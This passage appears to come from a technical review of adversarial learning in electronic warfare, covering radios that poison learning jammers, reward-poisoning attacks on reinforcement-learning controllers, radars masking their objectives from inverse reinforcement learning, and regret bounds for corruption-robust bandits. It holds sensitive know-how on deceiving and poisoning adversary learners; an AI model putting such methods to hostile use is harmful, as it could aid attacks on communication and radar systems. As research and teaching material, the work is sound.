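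Erpek and colleagues tried the defence at several levels against all three jammers:

| Slots with a wrong action | Successful packets the learning jammer missed | Throughput, learning jammer | Throughput, threshold jammer | Throughput, random jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2% | 0.050 | 0.140 | 0.383 |
| 10% | 17.5% | 0.132 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
| 20% | 32.8% | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.306 |
| 30% | 33.9% | 0.194 | 0.100 | 0.268 |
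| 40% | 35.8% | 0.178 | 0.098 | 0.230 |
| 50% | 39.0% | 0.170 | 0.084 | 0.192 |

Against the learning jammer, throughput peaks at 0.216, when the radio acts wrongly in a fifth of the slots. A short calculation explains why more mistakes backfire. Throughput is roughly the number of packets that would arrive without jamming, multiplied by the share that the jammer misses. The random jammer always hits half the slots, so the last column isolates what the mistakes themselves cost: each additional 10 per cent of wrong actions removes a tenth of the original throughput. At the 20 per cent level the radio could therefore deliver about 0.61 packets per slot with nobody jamming. The jammer misses 32.8 per cent of those, which leaves 0.20. (The reported figure is slightly higher, presumably because a few jammed packets still get through.)

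At the 50 per cent level, the radio could deliver only 0.38 packets per slot even without jamming. Going from the 20 per cent level to the 50 per cent level cuts its possible deliveries by more than a third but raises the jammer's misses by less than a fifth. Most of the effect on the jammer comes from the radio's first hundred or so mistakes in 500 slots.

By the same arithmetic, a radio that left the defence running at its best setting when nobody was jamming would lose about 20 per cent of its throughput. Under attack, the defence recovers less than a quarter of the throughput lost to jamming. Throughput rose more, to 0.436, when Erpek and colleagues doubled the distance between the jammer and the receiver and used no defence.

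### Jammers with nothing to unlearn

As the table shows, the defence leaves the radio worse off against the other two jammers. A random jammer transmits regardless of what the radio does, and a threshold jammer responds only to the current signal strength. Neither trains on the radio's behaviour, so each deliberate mistake wastes a slot without corrupting any training data.

Since the radio may not know which kind of jammer it faces, it searches for the best level of mistakes by trial. It measures its throughput at several levels, keeps the best one and then tries smaller steps around it. Against the learning jammer, levels of 15 and 25 per cent gave throughputs of 0.182 and 0.202, so the radio stayed at 20 per cent. Against the other two jammers, it settled on making no mistakes. The search took ten rounds of 500 slots, so it can keep up only if the type of jammer changes more slowly than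 that.

Tuning by throughput has its own weakness, because the jammer controls much of the throughput. A jammer could hold back whenever the radio stopped making deliberate mistakes, wait for the radio to settle on making none, and then learn from its real behaviour. Erpek and colleagues did not test such a jammer.

The learning jammer was not a weak opponent, however. Erpek and colleagues trained it afresh on the poisoned examples at each level of defence and re-optimised the size and settings of its network. But it did not check for false labels, and it might have done better by discarding examples that contradicted an otherwise clear pattern.

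The jammer stops collecting acknowledgements once it starts to attack, so any mistakes the radio makes after that don't affect the jammer's training. To be protected from the first attack, the radio has to accept the 20 per cent loss before there is any jamming.

A jammer could also give up learning and use a threshold instead. At the 20 per cent level, the threshold jammer holds the radio's throughput to 0.120, compared with 0.216 under the learning jammer. If the radio must commit to a level before the jammer picks the more damaging of these two methods, the result is what game theorists call a Stackelberg game. The radio's best choice among the six levels in the table is then 10 per cent, which guarantees a throughput of 0.124. That is more than double the 0.050 of an undefended radio, but the gain is less than half of what the radio achieves against the learning jammer at the 20 per cent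 level. The calculation assumes that the jammer has found the best threshold, which Erpek and colleagues consider difficult without tracking acknowledgements.

### Two learners on sixteen channels

A radio with a single channel can avoid the jammer only by not transmitting, while a radio with more channels can switch to another. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a radio with 16 channels, two of which were good in any time slot. The good pair moved through the list of channels in a regular order that the radio had to discover. The radio tried one channel per slot and received a reward of +1 if the channel was good and −1 if it was bad. After training, it chose a good channel about 95 per cent of the time.

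The jammer is also a reinforcement learning agent. It can block one channel per slot, observes only the channel it picks, and earns the highest reward for choosing the same good channel as the radio. Neither agent starts with information about the other's design.

Constant jamming would eventually push the radio into a new policy, which the jammer would have to learn from scratch. The jammer therefore attacks in cycles. It stops when the radio starts to recover, and the radio goes back to its old policy because the old channels work again. The jammer listens and retrains for 200 slots, then resumes the attack. It also stops learning while the radio is doing badly, since it would gain little from imitating the radio's choices then. These cycles cut the average accuracy to 14 per cent for a radio that kept exploring in a tenth of its slots. A jammer that could attack in only 30 per cent of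 slots still held the accuracy to 34.6 per cent.

This attack affects both training and operation. By choosing when packets fail, the jammer influences which policy the radio learns and, more importantly, which one it keeps. The jammer doesn't falsify any records, because the failures are real.

Wang and colleagues tried three defences. The simplest makes the radio less predictable. It ranks the channels by how promising they look and picks among them at random, with odds that depend on its recent accuracy. When accuracy rises, the radio picks channels it ranks low more often, because the jammer also learns from a run of successes. This raised accuracy to 39 per cent, assuming the radio can tell whether a jammed channel would otherwise have been good. Without that information, accuracy was about 30 per cent.

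A more successful defence uses a surrogate model of the jammer. The jammer tries to predict the radio's choices, so the radio can use those choices to train the surrogate itself. If the surrogate picks the radio's top-ranked channel, the radio chooses at random from its ranking, usually avoiding that channel. The choice is random because the jammer could learn to predict a consistent switch to the second-best channel. If the surrogate picks any other channel, the radio uses its top-ranked one. The surrogate chose the same channel as the real jammer 82 per cent of the time, and the radio's accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

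That is close to the accuracy without an attack, partly because the jammer can block only one of the two good channels. A radio that can predict the jammer therefore almost always has a good channel left. The method would help much less against a jammer that could block both. It also assumes that the jammer is a learning agent of roughly the kind the radio imitates.

For the remaining defence, Wang and colleagues trained two policies that move between channels in very different ways. The radio switches policies when its accuracy drops below a threshold such as 40 per cent, so the jammer repeatedly has to start learning again. Under attack, accuracy averaged about 52 per cent. Without an attack, the two policies reached only 80.5 and 71.5 per cent, so Wang and colleagues would keep the original policy for times when there is no attack.

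Although this pair of policies protects less well, it can help the radio tell an attack from a real change in its surroundings. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the good channels, both policies failed and accuracy dropped almost to zero, whereas under jamming it fluctuated around 55 per cent. The radio can therefore switch to the pair when its accuracy falls. If accuracy partly recovers, it treats the drop as an attack and brings in the imitation jammer; otherwise it retrains. The test relies on the jammer having learned one particular habit of the radio's, while a change in the channels disrupts all of them. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the test for one kind of change, and an attacker who knew about it could try to imitate that change by jamming both policies equally well.

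In all these experiments, the jammer trained for 200,000 slots before it met a defence, then continued its usual cycle of short retraining. Wang and colleagues do not report giving it another 200,000 slots to learn against the finished defence. All the results come from simulation.

### Staying below the jammer's threshold

Many anti-jamming studies train the radio against a jammer that does not react to what the radio does. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues argue in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a policy trained this way fails once a jammer adapts. Their jammer listens for a transmission and jams if the received signal is above a threshold. It raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 to save energy after a time slot in which it jammed, and lowers it again after a slot in which it did not.

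The radio uses the Q-learning rule from the start of this reference and does not observe the threshold. Its state is a single bit, which records whether the jammer hit the previous transmission, and its action is one of 101 power levels between 0 and 1. The reward is the data rate the link can support.

Suppose that half the radio's power reaches the jammer. A radio that has just avoided jamming can transmit at a power of nearly 0.4 without crossing the lower threshold, for a rate of about 2.3 bits per second per hertz. It could instead transmit at full power, let the jammer hit that slot, and use the higher threshold to transmit at nearly 0.8 in the next one. The second slot would have a rate of about 3.2, but the jammed slot would carry nothing, so the average would be only 1.6. Staying below the lower threshold is better, but a learner can discover this only if its estimates account for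 how its action in one slot changes the threshold in the next.

In the simulation, the radio learned to stay below the threshold. Over 20,000 training episodes it collected a total reward of 36,552, compared with 429 for a radio that always used full power. When the jammer moved and received the radio's signal more strongly, the jamming rate jumped, but the radio recovered within a few episodes by lowering its power. With two channels and a choice of signal formats, the learning radio collected 43,737, compared with 22,195 for a radio that changed channels on a fixed schedule. The advantage is smaller because even a simple radio can sometimes avoid the jammer by being on the other channel.

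This jammer reacts but does not learn, so it has no training for the radio to poison. The radio does learn while under attack, but the jammer does not try to mislead it. A more sophisticated jammer might also occasionally jam very quiet transmissions, and so teach the radio to lower its power more than necessary. The 2025 experiments do not cover that case.

*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) applies online learning to a radar, which adjusts its choice of frequencies after each round according to how well its signal stood out from the jamming. The paper measures success by regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. The three simulated jammers follow set rules, so here too they interfere with the radar's operation but don't try to corrupt what it learns.

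### Fooling a jammer that has finished training

A jammer that has stopped learning is still vulnerable to evasion. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making*, Zhang, Li and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology (2026) pit a radar against a jammer that has learned by reinforcement how to respond to the radar's pulses. The radar deliberately changes its pulses so that the jammer chooses poor responses.

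The radar has no access to the jammer's network, so it first trains a surrogate on examples of the jammer's behavior. It then uses the surrogate to calculate which changes to its pulses would mislead the jammer most. The search takes large steps at first and smaller ones later. After each step, it returns any pulse setting that has left its permitted range to that range, because the radar must be able to transmit the resulting pulse.

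Zhang and colleagues report that the altered pulses disrupted the jammers and improved the radar's detection of targets. They mention no hardware test in their summary. The attack affects only the jammer's operation, but if the jammer kept learning while operating, the same pulses would also enter its training data. They might then poison its training, or the jammer might learn to recognize them.

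Deception can also let a radio benefit from a jammer's power. *DeepFake* (2020) simulates a transmitter that learns when to deceive a jammer, which attacks as soon as it detects a signal. The transmitter then uses the power in the jamming, so it can do better when the jammer uses more power. The jammer follows a fixed rule, so here too the deception affects only its operation, not its training.

*Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (Hazra and Harshan, 2026) uses hardware to study how a radio can hide a change of frequency band from a jammer. The jammer attacks one band while watching the others in case its victim moves. The victim moves to the band of a cooperating user, and the two divide their transmitting power between both bands so that the energy on each looks much as it did before. The jammer then keeps attacking the original band, which no longer matters.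 The method requires a willing helper nearby and a secret key that the two share.

Hazra and Harshan implemented the situations before and after the move on software-defined radios, which are real radios that process signals in software. They used the recorded energy levels to train four kinds of machine-learning detector for the jammer to use. In some tests, the detectors also trained on examples of the countermeasure, but they still could not detect it with high probability. These tests come closer to an attacker optimised against the finished defence than most of the work described so far. But the detectors are classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents, and the victim hides from them without corrupting their training.

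The jammer can also try to mislead the radio. In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), a simulated jammer learns by reinforcement to disrupt a link over 64 channels without triggering the receiver's detector, which had trained on normal traffic and three familiar kinds of jamming. A second detector, which groups unfamiliar signals together as they arrive and adapts to them, caught between 86 and 92 per cent of the new jamming, compared with 68 to 76 per cent for an existing method. This jammer only evades detection, but a patient one could also poison a detector that keeps adapting to whatever it receives.

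### Poisoning the radio's rewards

Poisoning gives the defender no inherent advantage in a radio contest. The Chinese review *认知电子战智能攻防研究* (roughly "Research on intelligent attack and defence in cognitive electronic warfare") lists data poisoning, backdoors and altered inputs among the threats to electronic-warfare systems that learn.

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, simulated an attack on a radio controller's reward during training. Obstacles block the direct path between a transmitter and its receiver, so the signal reflects off a panel of small elements on a building. The controller learns to set the transmitting power and the phase angle at which each element reflects the signal. Its reward is the data rate.

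The controller uses an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic, in which two neural networks, the critics, separately estimate the value of each action. A large gap between their estimates suggests that the estimates are still uncertain. The attacker records the last 200 gaps and considers attacking a step if its gap is larger than three quarters of them. It attacks a random selection of those steps, to avoid a noticeable pattern, by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward.

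In one comparison, an attacker who altered the reward at half of the eligible steps, or about one in eight of all steps, did more damage than one who altered it at every second step. The timing of the false rewards therefore mattered more than their number, and this held in averages over ten random seeds. Poisoning also removed much of the benefit of a larger panel. Without an attack, going from 6 to 16 elements raised the data rate substantially, but the poisoned controller could not learn to use the extra elements well. Tashman and Cherkaoui did not test a defence or use hardware.

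Their attacker strikes where the victim is least certain, while the radio in the 2018 study made its mistakes where it was most certain. The radio did this to spoil a pattern that the jammer would otherwise learn easily, and its own confidence indicated where that pattern was strongest. The reward attacker tries to shift estimates that have not yet settled, which requires seeing the outputs of the victim's critics at every step and being able to change the rewards. An enemy would probably have to break into the controller to do both. The 2018 radio needed no access to the jammer, as long as the jammer was listening.

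## A radar that hides its objective from an observer

A radar can hide its objective from an enemy by making deliberate mistakes, as the radio did to spoil its jammer's training. A cognitive radar adapts its transmissions to what it observes, for example by changing its pulses or dividing its beam among several targets. It chooses whatever best serves its objective within its resources. An enemy who can work out that objective can predict the radar's choices and plan its jamming around them.

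Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) study how a radar can defeat this inference, and call their method inverse-inverse reinforcement learning. Lockheed Martin, Berry's employer, funded the research with the US Army and Air Force research offices.

### Manoeuvres as prices

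In the main example, the enemy is the radar's target, such as a drone. The drone manoeuvres on purpose and records how the radar responds. Each manoeuvre is a probe, and p lists how erratically the drone moves in each component of its motion. The response x lists how precisely the radar measures each component.

Precision has a cost. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains that sharper measurement of one target can make the radar more visible or worsen its view of others. The model therefore gives the radar an allowance of 1 for each probe. With two components, the radar must keep

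p(1)x(1) + p(2)x(2) ≤ 1

The radar is like a shopper with one dollar to spend. The drone's movements act as prices, and the left side, written p·x for short, is the cost of the response. The enemy can therefore use an economists' test of whether a shopper's purchases fit any consistent set of preferences.

### The revealed-preference test

The test asks whether there is any objective under which all the observed choices were optimal. According to Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, there is one exactly when the enemy can find a value v for each response and a positive weight w for each probe such that, for every pair of observations k and s,

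vₛ ≤ vₖ + wₖ(pₖ·xₛ − pₖ·xₖ)

The weight wₖ measures how much the radar would have gained from a little more allowance at probe k. If response s would have used less of the allowance than the response the radar chose, then s must have a lower value, or the radar would have chosen it. Linear programming can check all the inequalities together.

Suppose the drone sends the probes (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5), and the radar answers with (1.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.6). Each response costs exactly 1 at its own probe. At the other probe it would have cost 3.25, which is 2.25 over the allowance. The inequalities become

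v₂ ≤ v₁ + 2.25w₁ and v₁ ≤ v₂ + 2.25w₂

Setting all four unknowns to 1 satisfies both, so the radar passes.

A radar that answered (0.2, 0.45) and then (0.45, 0.2) would fail. Each response again costs 1 at its own probe, but only 0.625 at the other. The inequalities would require v₁ and v₂ each to be smaller than the other. No objective can explain those choices, because each time the radar rejected a cheaper response that it chose the other time.

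When a radar passes the test, the theorem also gives the enemy a family of objectives that fit its responses. To predict the response to a new probe, the enemy keeps every response that, together with the earlier ones, would still pass the test. Two observations narrow the prediction very little. After the two above, every way of dividing the full allowance is still possible for a probe of (1, 1). The simulations in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* therefore use 50 probes.

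### Making the true objective fit badly

The radar knows its own objective, so it can calculate by how much that objective passes the enemy's test. Suppose it is maximising √x(1) + √x(2), one of the objectives in the simulations. The responses (1.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.6) are its best choices, each giving a value of 1.58, and the weight w is 0.79. Both inequalities hold by a margin of 0.79 × 2.25 = 1.78. Pattanayak and colleagues reason that an objective with a large margin looks like a good estimate to the enemy.

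The radar shrinks the margin by departing from its best choices x*. It picks responses that minimise the total performance lost,

Σ [u(x*ₖ) − u(xₖ)]

where u is its true objective. Each response must stay within the allowance, and the new margin must be at most (1 − η) times the old one. The setting η runs from 0, for no masking, to 1, for the most masking. (One passage in the paper describes η the other way round, but the equations and the 2025 monograph fit this reading.) The problem is non-convex, so standard solvers find only a local optimum.

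The example's trade-off calculation keeps w at 0.79, in line with a companion paper, *Meta-Cognition* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022).

| Masking | Response to first probe | Response to second probe | Margin | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 0.1) | (0.1, 1.6) | 1.78 | 0% |
| Half | (1.0, 0.25) | (0.25, 1.0) | 0.89 | 5% |
| Full | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 20% |

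Halving the margin reduces the radar's performance by 5 per cent, and removing the other half reduces it by another 15. With full masking, the radar hides its objective by giving the same response to both probes, which means it no longer adapts to them.

The two inequalities have equal gaps in this example. When the gaps differ, the formula in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* uses the largest as the margin, while the one in *Meta-Cognition* uses the smallest. The smallest fits the stated aim better, since a single broken inequality is enough to fail the test.

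The half-masked responses are also exactly what a radar would choose to maximise the product x(1) × x(2). An enemy who concluded that this was the radar's objective would expect a probe of (0.25, 2) to produce the response (2, 0.25). The radar's true best response is about (3.56, 0.06), so once the radar stopped masking, the enemy would mispredict its response.

In this example, an objective still fits the data under full masking, although Pattanayak and colleagues write that none does. The radar always gives the same response, so its responses are always consistent and the enemy's test still accepts them. An objective that favours equal precision in both components would explain this behaviour.

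Their simulations with accurate measurements used four components. The radar lost more performance as η increased, and an objective based on squares needed changes only about a tenth as large as one based on square roots. They conclude that small sacrifices in performance confuse the enemy considerably. But their graphs use η itself as the measure of confusion, and the radar sets η. They do not report the outcome that matters for the radar, which is how much worse the enemy became at predicting or jamming it.

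A radar can also hide its resource limit. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), another companion paper, assumes that the enemy already knows the radar's objective and wants to learn the limit. The radar deliberately departs from its limit just enough to reduce the margin as required. In a simulation with 100 probes and six components, more masking required larger departures. A radar could exceed a self-imposed limit this way, but not a hardware maximum.

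### When the enemy's measurements are noisy

Measurement noise can make even a consistent radar appear to break the inequalities. The enemy calculates the smallest allowance for error that would make all the inequalities hold, and compares it with what noise alone would usually require. If the allowance is too large, the enemy concludes that the radar is not maximising anything. A significance level chosen by the enemy, such as 5 per cent, limits the chance of reaching this conclusion about a radar that is maximising something.

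The radar tries to cause that mistake. It minimises its lost performance minus λ times an error probability, so a larger λ puts more weight on concealment. The search starts from the best responses, shifts them all in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, compares the results and steps towards the better one.

*Meta-Cognition* gives figures for 20 probes and three components:

| Weight on concealment, λ | Error probability at 5% level | Performance lost | Error probability at 20% level | Performance lost |
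|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.49 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.077 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.4 |

The paper gives no unit for the losses, but the best response in this set-up is worth about 1.2 on average, so a loss of 0.043 is roughly 4 per cent or less under any natural interpretation. The search did not always find the best trade-off. At the 5 per cent level, the responses it found for λ = 100,000 confuse the enemy more than those for λ = 10,000 and have a smaller loss, so they would have been better for λ = 10,000 too.

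The enemy's measurements were poor to begin with, because the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.45 in each component while the radar's best responses averaged only about 0.2. The table has no row for an unmasked radar, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from noise alone. Pattanayak and colleagues found the same general pattern for both pulse selection and beam allocation, using 50 probes, four components and slightly more noise.

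A more serious problem with the error probability is that it measures how often the radar's *true* objective fails the noisy test, while the enemy's detector searches for *any* objective that passes. The detector must therefore dismiss the radar at most as often as the table suggests, and it can be far less often. According to *Meta-Cognition*, the radar's responses become constant and the error probability reaches its maximum as λ grows without limit. But constant responses satisfy Afriat's inequalities, so at the 5 per cent level the detector would still accept the radar as an optimiser at least 95 per cent of the time. The figure of 0.93 is evidence that the true objective fits badly, but it does not mean that the enemy would mistake the radar for one that doesn't adapt.

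### Poisoning by behaviour alone

Masking is a form of data poisoning if the term covers corrupting any data from which an enemy draws conclusions. The enemy's dataset consists of its probes and the radar's responses. The radar cannot change the probes, and it falsifies no measurements, because it really transmits the responses that the enemy records. It corrupts the enemy's inference only by changing how it responds, and the performance it is willing to lose acts as its corruption budget.

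The enemy in these papers estimates the radar's objective by solving a set of inequalities. It is not a reinforcement learning agent, so the radar distorts an estimate rather than a policy. In the simulations, the radar also calculates its responses from an objective it already knows instead of learning them by trial and error.

To hide its objective, the radar must know which test the enemy uses and, in the noisy case, how the enemy's measurement errors are distributed. It also receives all the probes before it chooses any responses, whereas a radar tracking a real drone has to respond to each manoeuvre as it happens. Pattanayak and colleagues leave continuous interaction to future work. If no enemy is observing the radar, masking lowers its performance without any benefit.

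*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) covers a related problem in which an agent tries to mislead an observer during a single run, and the observer chooses from a known set of possible objectives. The radar's enemy starts by considering every possible objective but sees many responses, so the radar has to keep misleading it over a series of probes.

### An enemy who expects masking

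The 2022 papers assume that the enemy does not know the radar is masking. Pattanayak and colleagues say this is consistent with other research on counter-countermeasures. They suggest treating an informed enemy as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which the enemy commits to its probes and the radar responds. They did not solve this game, because it might have no unique equilibrium in fixed strategies. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also leaves open how an enemy could design probes that defeat the masking.

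An enemy that knew about the masking could start its search at the edge of the set of objectives that fit the data, rather than favouring the centre, because masking pushes the true objective towards the edge. It could also calculate how a radar with each candidate objective would mask itself and compare the results with what it observed. This is easier when measurements are accurate, because the radar's procedure then has no deliberate randomness.

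The enemy might still be unsure after the search. In the two-probe example, a half-masked radar with the square-root objective behaves exactly like an unmasked radar that maximises the product, so the enemy could not tell which one it faced even if it knew about masking. More probes could separate them. With full masking, the responses in the example carry almost no information about the objective, but the radar loses 20 per cent of its performance.

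Later work does not seem to have settled the question. Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph presents the masking method again but does not extend it to an informed enemy. It also describes how an enemy can adjust its probes to make its detector less likely to mistake a non-optimising radar for an optimising one, but masking aims to cause the opposite error.

*Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) improves the enemy's inference by estimating several objectives at once, since a single objective may not explain the behavior of a radar that switches between tasks. This could affect masking, because an enemy might treat the masked responses as a separate mode of operation. *Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan* (2024) proposes another way for a radar with several functions to hide its plans.

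*Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) concerns how a defender can estimate the current beliefs of an attacker's adaptive system. A masking radar could use this estimate to check whether its deception was working, but an enemy could use the same kind of method on the radar.

*Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-Jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies a simpler contest in which both sides adapt. A radar and a jammer choose frequencies over four pulses, and a learning algorithm searches for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing only its own. The radar would not need to keep its equilibrium strategy secret, because the jammer could not exploit knowing it. In simulation, the algorithm approached equilibrium faster than two alternatives. But the game has about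 332 million possible endings even with only three frequencies, and its radar has no hidden objective to protect.

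## What can be proved about a learner with corrupted data

The network, radio and radar defences described so far have been tested, but none has a guarantee against attackers outside those tests. Mathematicians have proved such guarantees for simpler learners. Nearly all of these proofs assume a limit on how much the attacker can falsify, then bound the damage.

### How much falsification reverses a ranking

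Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. The better action has an average reward of 0.8 and the worse one 0.6. An attacker replaces a random share e of the rewards, reporting 0 for the better action and 1 for the worse one. The average observed reward is then 0.8(1 − e) for the better action and 0.6(1 − e) + e for the worse one.

The worse action looks better when e is greater than 0.2(1 − e), which happens when e exceeds one sixth. Below that share, a learner with plenty of data on both actions still ranks them correctly without any defence. If the true averages differ by Δ, the threshold is Δ/(1 + Δ), so the ranking of two actions only 0.02 apart reverses once e exceeds about 2 per cent.

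Replacing rewards at random wastes effort. If every reward is either 0 or 1, a fifth of the better action's rewards are 0 already, and the attacker gains nothing by replacing those. An attacker who can choose would change only the better action's 1s and the worse action's 0s. The averages become 0.8 − e and 0.6 + e, and the ranking reverses above 10 per cent. (If each action paid exactly its average every time, choosing would not help, and the threshold would stay at one sixth.)

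An attacker who can choose which records to corrupt may also concentrate on an action the learner has rarely tried. If there are 900 records of the worse action and 100 of the better one, changing 21 of the better action's rewards from 1 to 0 corrupts 2.1 per cent of the data and lowers that action's average from 0.80 to 0.59.

### Regret when corruption has a limit

The simplest setting for a guarantee is the bandit problem, which has only one state. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of A actions and observes only that action's reward. Without an attacker, a good learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

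*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) added an attacker with a corruption budget C, which limits the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any action's reward in each round. The attacker sees the past, the current rewards and the probability of each action, but not which action the learner picks in the current round.

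They started from a standard method that tries all remaining actions in turn and permanently drops one when its average reward is clearly too low. After n tries of each action, each average has a margin of error of √(L/n), where L = log(2AT/δ) and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The learner drops an action when its average falls below another's by more than the sum of their margins. For the two actions above, with T = 100,000 and δ = 5 per cent, L is about 15.9. An attacker who sets all the better action's rewards to 0 can make the learner drop it after 177 tries of each action. This uses about 142 units of corruption, and the learner then loses 0.2 in each of the remaining 99,600 or so rounds.

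Widening each margin to √(L/n) + C/n fixes this, because C units of corruption can shift an average over n tries by at most C/n. If the observed averages match the true ones, the learner now drops the worse action after about 1,590 tries for C = 0, 2,490 for C = 50 and 8,720 for C = 500.

Lykouris and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most (log(AT/δ) + C)/Δ summed over the inferior actions, up to a constant factor. The theorem requires C to be a true upper limit. The protection also reduces performance when no one attacks, because the learner still makes the extra tries. In the example, preparing for C = 500 reduces reward by about 1,430 units.

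Their main algorithm does not need C as an input. It runs about log T copies of the method and picks one at random in each round, choosing each later copy less often. A copy that runs once in 64 rounds receives on average a sixty-fourth of the corruption, or about one unit of a budget of 64. Corruption has little effect on these slow copies, and when one of them drops an action, all the faster ones drop it too. The regret is at most of order (AC + log T)/Δ, again summed over the inferior actions and with further logarithmic factors.

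If an attacker can corrupt C rounds, no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C. Suppose two actions truly give rewards of 1 and 0, and the attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess which is better during those rounds, so it loses C/2 in reward on average.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, separated the cost of corruption from the gap Δ. Their algorithm works in epochs of increasing length and never drops an action for good. It keeps trying apparently poor actions a few times per epoch and bases its choices only on the previous epoch, so false data soon stops mattering. Its regret is at most of order AC plus roughly the usual log T/Δ terms, without knowledge of C. But the constants are large. With two actions, a million rounds and δ = 5 per cent, the first epoch alone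 takes about 18,000 rounds. (A later section covers tests of robust bandit algorithms against attackers that learn.)

### When the attacker sees the action first

Choosing at random protects these algorithms only if the attacker must decide what to corrupt before seeing the choice. The intruder in the Australian network studies falsified each report after the defender had acted. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies this stronger attacker, who sees the action and its reward before deciding what the learner will observe. In this setting, C counts only changes to rewards that the learner receives.

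A learner that knows C can still defend itself by widening its margins. Wang and colleagues proved that its regret is then at most order AC plus the usual log T/Δ terms. They also proved that, when T is greater than AC, some attack forces a regret of at least order AC on any algorithm. Against the weaker attacker, the best algorithms lose only order C.

*On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for a lower bound of this kind. The learner has A actions, and the attacker can falsify up to C rewards. If the learner tries every action at least C times, it spends about AC rounds, mostly on poor actions. If it tries some action fewer than C times, the attacker can falsify every reward from that action, and the learner never finds out that this action was the best.

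The problem is much harder when C is unknown. If a learner's clean regret is at most R, some attack with a budget of order R can make it lose reward at a steady rate for the whole run, so better clean performance lets an attacker succeed with a smaller budget. This happens because a learner with low clean regret soon stops trying actions that look poor, and the attacker has to falsify the best action's rewards only a few times.

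*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for rewards that depend linearly on d features of the situation and action. In this setting, a budget of order R/d is enough. The paper's algorithm gives less weight to rewards from unfamiliar situations, where one false reward can shift the estimates most. If the corruption stays within a tolerance C̄ chosen by the designer, regret is at most of order d√T + dC̄, ignoring logarithms, but there is no useful guarantee if the corruption exceeds C̄.

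Setting the corruption tolerance C̄ to √T keeps clean regret at its usual order. Over a million rounds, the tolerance is then 1,000, a thousandth of the total change an attacker could make if rewards run from 0 to 1. The lower bound implies that no algorithm with equally good clean regret can tolerate corruption of a larger order. With ten features, raising the tolerance to 10,000 would increase the upper bound on regret from about 20,000 to 110,000, even without an attack.

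Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, had already found that the extra regret grows with C when the learner knows the budget and with C² when it does not. For ordinary bandits with an unknown budget, Wang and colleagues proved bounds of order √(AT) + AC² and AC√T, apart from logarithms. The form of a bound makes a great difference over a million rounds, even without the constants and the number of actions:

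| Total corruption C | √T + C | √T + C² | C√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

A learner can lose at most one million units of reward in a million rounds, so the last two bounds are uninformative once C reaches 1,000.

### From single choices to sequences

In full reinforcement learning, an attacker can also corrupt the transitions. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee that covers both false rewards and transitions when the learner sees only the results of its own actions. The learner trains in episodes of H steps each, and the attacker corrupts C episodes.

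Eliminating bad actions is not enough here. Suppose a valuable state lies 20 steps away, and the learner must choose correctly between two actions at each step. A learner that picks at random among the remaining actions reaches that state about once in a million episodes. The 2019 algorithm therefore combines elimination with optimism, meaning a preference for actions that could still turn out well. Its regret bound contains the usual √T term multiplied by C + 1, and another term that grows with C². Both terms grow at least as fast as T once C reaches about √T, so the bound is then vacuous.

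*On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) gives a regret bound in which the corruption level C adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, provided C is known. With S states, A actions and T episodes, regret is at most of order √(SAT) + S²A + CSA, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a lower bound shows that this is tight.

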